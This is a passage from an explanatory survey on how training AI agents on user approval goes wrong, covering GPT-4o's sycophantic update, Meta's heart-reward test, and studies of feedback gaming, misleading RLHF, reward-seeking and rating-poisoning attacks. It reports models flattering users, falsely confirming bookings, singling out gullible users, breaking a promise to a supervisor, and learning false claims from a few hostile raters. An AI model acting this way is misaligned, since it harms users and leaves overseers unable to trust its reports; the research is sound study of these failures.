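| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The honest answer has the higher primary score, by the same margin at every value of w. Once w passes one third, though, the flattering answer gets more total reward, and training makes it more likely. A small weight on thumbs ratings can therefore look harmless even though a somewhat larger one reverses the model's behaviour.

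OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data in the same update. It called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report that OpenAI's teams concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

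An experiment at Meta isolates this kind of effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward, with helpfulness and safety weighted at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Users sent each version at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

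| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, not from the users in the test. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

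The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to end conversations, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the model replied to a user's hello by saying it had been nice chatting. A member of OpenAI's staff found that GPT-4o's April update had the opposite fault and tried too hard to keep the conversation going. The habit a model picks up therefore depends on when and why people press the button, which its developers may not know in advance.

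Meta's reward model was good at predicting what users would click on, but that was not the same as what helped them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the model's scores closely matched the actual rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

### Why the trials did not stop the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small share of users, and they liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

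This trial could offer little protection, because OpenAI judged its results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The Playhouse project's final evaluation also relied on live users, but those users had asked for something specific and could see whether the agent had done it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe stronger concern within the company, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

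The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI responded quickly to an obvious fault, but the previous version was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though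 nobody can say how many of these the ratings contributed to.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

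OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people come back, the April update would have scored well, since its trial users returned more often. Asking people months later whether they had acted on the advice and were glad of it might be a better measure, but it would be slow and expensive.

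Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and outsiders could not verify them. OpenAI published some figures a week later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI defined and measured sycophancy itself. If it used the same scoring method in training and testing, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that method detects.

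OpenAI continued to learn from users' reactions. GPT-5 included a router, a component that decides whether a fast model or a slower, more thorough one should answer. The company trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models and which responses they preferred. It also used measured correctness, so the router did not depend on users' approval alone.

Robinson's talk describes another use of ratings, in which Cursor sorts thumbs ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then uses them to design tests and harder training tasks. These complaints affect what the model practises but do not directly determine which answers earn a reward.

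### When a bad answer comes to light

Cursor's users could check more of what they got than ChatGPT's users could. A programmer can run the code, and a crash shows that it is wrong however confidently the agent presented it. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant has no such test and may have wanted to hear it. Cursor observed behaviour while OpenAI asked for opinions, but that is only part of the difference. Returning to ChatGPT every day is also behaviour, and people can do it for months without finding out whether its advice was any good.

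The timing of the feedback also differed. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can check later whether the code is still there. People can give an answer a thumbs-up as soon as they have read it, before they act on it by, for example, resigning from a job or stopping a medicine. They could leave a thumbs-down later, but few are likely to scroll back to do so.

It is less clear which company found its errors faster. OpenAI took about two days after the full release, but it had missed the problem in its trial, and the milder sycophancy of the March version lasted for months. Cursor has not said how long Composer's shortcuts went unnoticed. Its five-hour cycle allows quick repairs, but it can also reinforce a bad habit several times a day.

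In OpenAI's case, the people who exposed the fault were also users. They complained publicly in their own words, which gave OpenAI much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating could. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them the company's most vocal users, and they may not have been typical, since many others had apparently enjoyed the same answers.

Cursor's advantage could shrink as its agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That seems right for a feature that plainly works or fails. But a programmer who returns after several hours to thousands of new lines of code may check only whether the program runs, so code with hidden faults could earn the same reward as good code.

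## How training for approval produces flattery, deception and manipulation

An agent that learns from approval is rewarded for a person's reaction, not for the work. Training reinforces whatever gets a good reaction, whether the agent helped or left out bad news. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call the second case feedback gaming, which means earning good feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it.

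Training for approval can produce deception even if nobody intends it and the agent has no plan to deceive. If the agent occasionally gives a misleading answer by chance and gets a better reaction than usual, training makes such answers more likely. For example, when someone asks for a cup near them, an agent could earn approval by moving the cup or by convincing them that it is already near enough. If convincing them works more often, training will favour it. An agent can also influence people's reactions without saying anything false. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned goodbyes that drew more hearts without helping anyone.

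### Picking the best of many answers

A small model shows why stronger training can make this worse. Let

A = B + M,

where A is the approval an answer gets, B is how much it benefits the person, and M is its influence, the part of the reaction that has nothing to do with benefit. Suppose that an assistant gives three kinds of advice, with made-up values:

| Answer | Share of answers | Benefit | Influence | Approval |
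|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound | 29% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Misleading | 1% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A developer now draws N answers and keeps the one with the most approval. This is a misleading answer if at least one of the N is misleading, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. It is a weak answer only if all N are weak, which has probability 0.7ᴺ. Otherwise, the developer keeps a sound answer.

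| Answers drawn | Chance that a misleading one wins | Average benefit | Average influence | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.15 | 0.08 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 10% | 4.41 | 0.76 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.83 | 5.07 | 6.90 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.03 | 7.95 | 7.98 |

With batches of up to ten answers, selecting for approval mostly replaces weak advice with sound advice, and people are better off. Larger batches almost always contain a sound answer, so approval can rise further only when misleading answers are selected. With 500 answers, the advice is nearly worthless, but a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress.

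Each round of reinforcement learning makes well-received answers more common, and the next round starts from there. Over many rounds, this has an effect similar to drawing 500 answers to each question, although reinforcement learning does not literally draw that many.

The outcome depends on the numbers. If misleading answers earned an approval of only 4, they would never beat a sound one, and selection would remove them. If benefit and influence followed independent bell curves of the same width, each would account for half of the gain in approval, however many answers the developer drew. Influence accounts for most of the gain when it can increase more than benefit can.

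Real reward models sometimes favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes a test on factual questions whose prompts were biased towards a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the corrections scored at least as high for the rest. Training on these scores would therefore encourage agreement with some mistakes and discourage it with others.

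### Where approval and benefit come apart

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why feedback can reward harmful behaviour. People often rate an answer before they know how it will turn out. They may be unable to see what an agent did, as when a booking assistant contacts an airline in the background. And many people like answers that agree with them.

They also point out that people's emotions, beliefs and preferences can change during a conversation, which matters especially for conventions. If an agent talks someone into a new standard of "near", no record can disprove it the way an airline's records can disprove a false claim about a booking. People influence each other's use of words all the time, and most of this is harmless. It becomes feedback gaming if the agent gets approval by convincing the person that the cup is already "near" when moving it would have served them better.

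### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can exploit these weaknesses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations, and another language model played all the users and predicted how they would rate the assistant. Training went in rounds, as in CerealBar. In each round, the best-rated and worst-rated conversations became positive and negative examples for KTO, one of the training methods from MultiRef, and the new model replaced the old one. This continued until ratings stopped rising.

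The four settings gave the model different ways to earn a good rating without helping:

| Setting | The user's situation | What improved the rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it, even with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | Confirm a booking that did not exist, or discourage the trip |
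| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, and users approved because they could not see the failed attempt. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if no error had occurred.

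These habits appeared within a few rounds. Outside the advice setting, the original model had shown almost none of them, although it often agreed with users about politics. Training larger Google Gemma 2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, also produced harmful behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem. When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapy model reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

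This experiment applies most directly to live agents that report on their own work. Like the booking assistant, a household robot could earn approval by falsely saying it has put the medicine away, if nobody checks. CerealBar's follower and MultiRef's listener could not write to their partners, so they had far fewer chances to win approval for tasks they had not done.

### Two users in a hundred

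Most people would probably disapprove of a therapist recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of simulated users. One group approved of harmful encouragement and came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other came across as independent and preferred sensible advice.

Even when only 2 percent of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading when the group was an even smaller share of users. Other differences in these users' backgrounds were enough to produce it, even when the model was not told outright that they were gullible.

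Made-up average ratings show how such a small group can matter:

| How the model behaves | Rating from independent users (98%) | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible with everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the average rating, so a model that could not tell the groups apart would learn to respond sensibly. Once it can tell them apart, it gets higher ratings by treating them differently. The overall average rises by only 0.012, which a developer could easily overlook, but the rating from each susceptible user triples. Training responds to the ratings of individual conversations, so the small size of the overall gain does not protect those users.

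This result is a problem for agents that learn conventions, because to do so well they have to notice how their partners differ. An agent that can learn that one person uses "near" to mean within arm's reach can also learn that another person never checks its work. Williams and colleagues compare harmful personalisation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues.

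Annotators who review recordings are harder to target. An agent usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. The Playhouse project had this protection during training, but its agents learned less about what each setter meant.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety training datasets. In the therapy setting, this did little even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data.

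The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and discard those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. To guide its judgments, they tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

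In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is probably harder to detect, because a traveller discovers a false confirmation at the airport at the latest, while someone who has decided not to travel may never suspect the assistant. In terms of A = B + M, the filter removes the kinds of influence it detects, and training then selects for the kinds it misses.

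In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o-mini filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the borderline ones it let through were enough to teach the model clearly harmful behaviour.

Standard tests often missed the change too. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores often barely differed from the original model's. The therapy model trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible showed no difference at all. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but did not make the therapy model much less harmful.

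A language model judge could spot the more blatant behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training, but it missed much of the subtle steering. Only the developer is likely to have such conversations. This suggests testing an agent that learns from its users on conversations with many kinds of users, rather than relying on an average score.

### Were these users too easy to fool?

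The obvious objection is that the study involved no real users. The researchers used a language model to determine what users liked, and in the advice setting they made harmful actions turn out to be pleasant, which they admit is unrealistic. They may have shown only that a model can learn to satisfy a badly designed simulation.

Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be very costly and might be unethical. They also argue that the simulated users do not have to be typical, because 2 percent was enough. If some real users reward harmful answers and a model can recognise those users, it has an incentive to treat them differently.

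This is a good reply to the claim that most people are more sensible. It is less certain that a model could pick out susceptible users among real people. Another language model wrote the simulated users' backgrounds to convey their character, while real people may reveal much less. Real ratings are also inconsistent and, like the hearts at Meta, rare, so a model would need far more conversations than in the simulation to learn to target a small group. A large company has that many conversations, but a research group with a hundred players does not.

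Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with human judges. They consider it a conservative test because annotators should be harder to game than users. That evidence now looks weaker than in 2024.

### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks that have correct answers. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. Once the models were trained, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

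These people judged finished outputs, and their judgements did not train the models. For the stories, the training reward came from two reward models, one trained on general preferences and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, it came from the two simplest automatic tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

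| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. Instead, they learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people usually tried.

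*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code. Carroll is also an author of the simulated-user study that had cited this experiment in its defence. The paper reports that the training program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories. This amounts to fixing B in A = B + M, because the model could seldom learn to be right and the reward could not measure whether it was, so training could improve little except persuasion.

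They then repaired the setup with the general reward model, which also meant switching to a newer language model that could fit the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training instead of falling as the reward rose. But when they kept the new model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text.

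Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging or retrain the models in the other two setups. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and nobody has measured how much this affected the result. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

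Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates the situation of real judges, who have no time to check long documents.

The experiment is now weak evidence about how ordinary annotator feedback affects a model that has the information it needs. It is better evidence about what can happen when neither the model nor the reward can determine what is true, because the human judges did accept more wrong answers.

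For a live agent, this matters most when its partner cannot easily verify the work. If an agent says it "checked" a document, for example, its partner will find it hard to tell whether it read the whole document or only the first page. People have conventions about what "checked" means, but an agent trained on approval could learn to use the word whenever it satisfies people, even if it hasn't done what they mean by it.

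### How people rate flattery

There is better evidence that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI-written reply that sided with either them or the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

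People who received sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62, 43 and 25 percent in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28, 21 and 10 percent. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers the first experiment and the live chat, reports that people in both rated the sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher in quality.

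Nine percent is a modest difference, but training can amplify modest differences if they are consistent. Changing the style from warm to machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI rather than a person. Developers therefore cannot expect a more neutral tone or an AI label to solve the problem.

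In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been justified in feeling more in the right. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Cheng and colleagues showed that people reward sycophancy, but they did not train a model on the ratings, so they did not measure how much sycophancy such training would produce.

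When an agent is learning conventions, sycophancy can look like receptiveness. An agent that accepts every name its partner suggests may earn good ratings without having learned any of them. A better test is whether it fetches the right object when the partner next uses the name.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings from people using Claude for their own purposes. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used a language model to search for conversations that could undermine users' judgement by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

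Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its moral judgements gave fewer thumbs-up than average, and in many of these conversations they expressed regret, such as by saying that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average. People can penalise an assistant for influence they notice and regret, but someone who has adopted a false belief usually does not know it is false.

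These ratings come from live users, which makes them more relevant to deployed agents than any simulation, but they are harder to interpret. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, the language model sometimes misclassified conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful influence, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. The share of harmful answers changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from, so the steep rise in the made-up example is not inevitable. Users' ratings seemed to favour harmful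 influence, whereas this reward model neither favoured it nor reliably removed it. Choosing among 32 answers is also milder selection than a full training run.

### Siding with the grader

Flattery influences the person who gives the feedback. An agent can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the agent, which may not be the person the agent is supposed to help.

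Such an agent is hard to recognise, because it behaves like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then compared the copies on ordinary tasks, using

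gap = R(grader wants it, users do not) − R(users want it, grader does not),

where R is how often a copy writes in that style. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other. If they mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might assume that users had the same taste.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, the later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later stages had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

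They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
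|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late stage had broken its promise almost as often before it saw any documents, so the first set did not make an honest model dishonest. The 9 percent figure is more informative, because the late stage mostly kept its promise once it had learned that honesty would earn the reward. This suggests that its honesty depended heavily on the grader.

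The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker or uncertain in some tests. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. No live users or human graders took part, so the result applies only by analogy to agents that learn from people.

The analogy is closest when the grader and the partner are different. In CerealBar and MultiRef, the reward came from the partner's own reactions, so an agent that followed the grader would mostly be following its partner. In the Playhouse, a stranger judged the recordings, and in OpenClaw-RL, a language model interpreted the user's replies. An agent trained in either of these ways could learn to use "near" as the grader does, even when its partner clearly means something else. Researchers could test this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method.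 They would train one copy of an agent on documents in which annotators accept a cup within a metre but users want it within reach, and another on documents in which the two standards are swapped. They would then compare where each copy puts the cup.

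## Hostile users, careless users and drifting language

An agent that learns from everyone also learns from people who teach it badly. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours, the account was repeating racially and politically charged messages and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets when Microsoft suspended it, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*.

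It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as proof that users can corrupt an agent that learns from them. Some users just asked it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Its other messages are harder to explain. Tay may have been learning from its conversations as it went, or it may have reused stock phrases and whatever the other person had just typed. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a "specific vulnerability" but did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out. The incident is good evidence that strangers will try to misuse a public chatbot, but it reveals little about how feedback changes a model.

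### How ten people can supply half the feedback

A few hostile users might seem harmless among millions of ordinary ones. But most ordinary users never rate anything. If they send M messages and rate a fraction r of the replies, and hostile users add b ratings, the hostile share of all ratings is

b / (b + rM).

At Meta, about one message in a thousand got a heart. At that rate, ordinary users would supply 1,000 ratings on a million messages, and ten people who rated 100 messages each would supply another 1,000, or half of the total. If ordinary users rated three quarters of the messages, the same ten people would supply about 0.1 percent of the ratings.

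One person can skew the ratings even more easily on a narrow subject. If 1,000 of the million messages are about a certain medicine, ordinary users will rate about one of the replies. Someone who rates ten replies about the medicine would then supply ten of the roughly eleven ratings.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could change what a model tells everyone else just by sending ordinary messages and rating the replies. The researchers simulated this user and mixed 200 of the user's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 percent, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

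The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings are about other things and barely counteract them. The medicine example works the same way.

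The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the false content appeared in only 16 percent of open answers. An insecure coding habit appeared in 60 percent, perhaps because the model could already produce such code and training only had to make it more likely. Most of the tests used the KTO training method. The researchers also tried DPO and call the effect comparable, but the multiple-choice figure they give for it is only 11 percent. The models were also small, at 7 billion parameters, and a company may have safeguards that these experiments lacked.

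### Deciding whom to trust

An obvious defence is to limit how much any one person can contribute. If each account counts for at most five ratings, the ten hostile people in the example supply 50 ratings against 1,000, or about 5 percent. The cap helps little in the medicine example, where one person would still supply five of six ratings, so a developer would also need to wait for several people to agree before changing answers on a subject. *Pref-GUIDE* had such a limit, giving each of 50 trainers' reward models one vote, though it was not built to withstand hostile trainers. Hillel and colleagues' results are a good argument for caps, but they did not test one. A determined person can also get around a cap by opening more accounts.

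Another defence is to estimate how reliable each person is. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used user-supplied labels to train a classifier to recognise offensive messages. They took the messages and correct labels from paid crowdworkers and simulated bad users by changing labels. Each user contributed about ten messages.

Their best method trains a model on part of the data, has it predict the labels in the rest, and repeats this until every label has a prediction. It then discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. From the remaining users, it drops only the individual labels that disagree. The table gives the final classifier's error rate when half of the users were bad:

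| Treatment | Users who mostly flip labels | Careless users who add random labels | Users who pass off only hard-to-spot offensive messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove all bad data perfectly | 8% | 6% | 5% |

When all users were honest, the best method of protection raised the error rate only slightly, from 4 percent to 5 percent.

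A softer version gives each label a score,

score = α f + (1 − α) g,

where f is the probability that the model assigns to this label, g is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and a doubtful label has an f of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.40, and a cutoff of 0.5 would remove the label. People do much the same when they discount a doubtful story from someone who has misled them before.

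Judging people by how well they agree with others works only if the others are mostly right. In the test shown in the last column of the table, nobody labelled the hard-to-spot messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to compare with the false ones, and every filter either made the results worse or failed to improve them.

Ju and colleagues also looked at conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers rated 31 percent of the human messages as poor, and 42 percent of those as rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the poor ones, but the researchers tested only detection here, not what a chatbot would have learned.

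When an agent is learning conventions, these filters could misclassify someone with unusual needs as an unreliable rater. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair may reject cup positions that most people accept as "near". Consistent feedback isn't enough to distinguish this person from a troll, who can be consistent too. It is probably safer to let unusual feedback change how the agent treats the person who gave it, but require wider agreement before changing the agent for everyone.

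### A year of learning on the job

Most bad feedback is probably not malicious. In Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), for example, polite goodbyes from simulated shoppers ruined several runs early on. Of 20 runs that learned from the shoppers' reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended the two weeks with between 0 and 3 points out of 100. The other thirteen all ended with at least 28, except one that never learned anything. A first night had at most six lessons, so one mistake could make up most of the training.

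A model that judged its own work avoided the problem of polite customers, but its improvement did not last either. Its score rose from about 13 points to 55 in the first week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second. When the model also received the customers' reactions, its score reached 45 and then fell to 23. Kongsilp ran this second version for a year in case it recovered, but it ended at 5. None of four ways of storing what the model had learned prevented the decline. By contrast, a run that trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded still scored 61 after a year.

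The self-judging models trained on many failed attempts, which may explain their decline. But they also got a second try at failed tasks and trained on the results, while the model with access to the true outcome did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning the simple skill of completing a purchase, which the model did in 19 percent of test tasks at the start and 99 percent after two weeks of correct lessons. It did not get better at choosing products.

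The version that waited for a clear verdict learned from only about two attempts a day, and it had faded by day 60. The model that knew the true outcomes learned from about 20 a day. Kongsilp suggests limiting that model to two a day to test whether the first version faded because it had so few attempts to learn from.

Correct lessons can also be unevenly spread across tasks. In the customer-service test, a somewhat larger model trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded, about three quarters of which concerned airlines. Its success rate rose from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 percent on phone support, which it never practised. There were only three such runs, but the pattern is plausible for any agent that learns from its successes, because an agent succeeds most often at what it can already do.

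### When "I agree" opens a counter-offer

An agent's language can also drift when nobody is teaching it badly. In language drift, the agent earns more reward while its words stop meaning what people take them to mean. *Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis et al., 2017) reports this in agents that bargain over books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

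The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then were trained by reinforcement learning on the points they won against a simulated partner. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers stopped updating the partner and gave the learner one imitation update after every four reward updates.

This kept its sentences fluent, but words of agreement still stopped committing the agent to a deal. The strongest agent, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, would write "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suspect it had learned that people in the human recordings rarely kept bargaining after a message that began this way, and so used these words to get its own offers accepted.

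Live partners found this frustrating. Against the simulated partner, the agent averaged 8.3 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people, it averaged only 4.6 to their 4.2, and 43 percent of the negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 24 percent for the agent trained only by imitation. The researchers blamed most of the failures on its stubborn bargaining, so the misuse of "I agree" may have contributed only a little.

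### Losing grammar, losing meaning

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished the ways language can drift. A speaker network described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one. During training, the listener was another network that learned alongside the speaker. Afterwards, people read the messages and did the listener's task.

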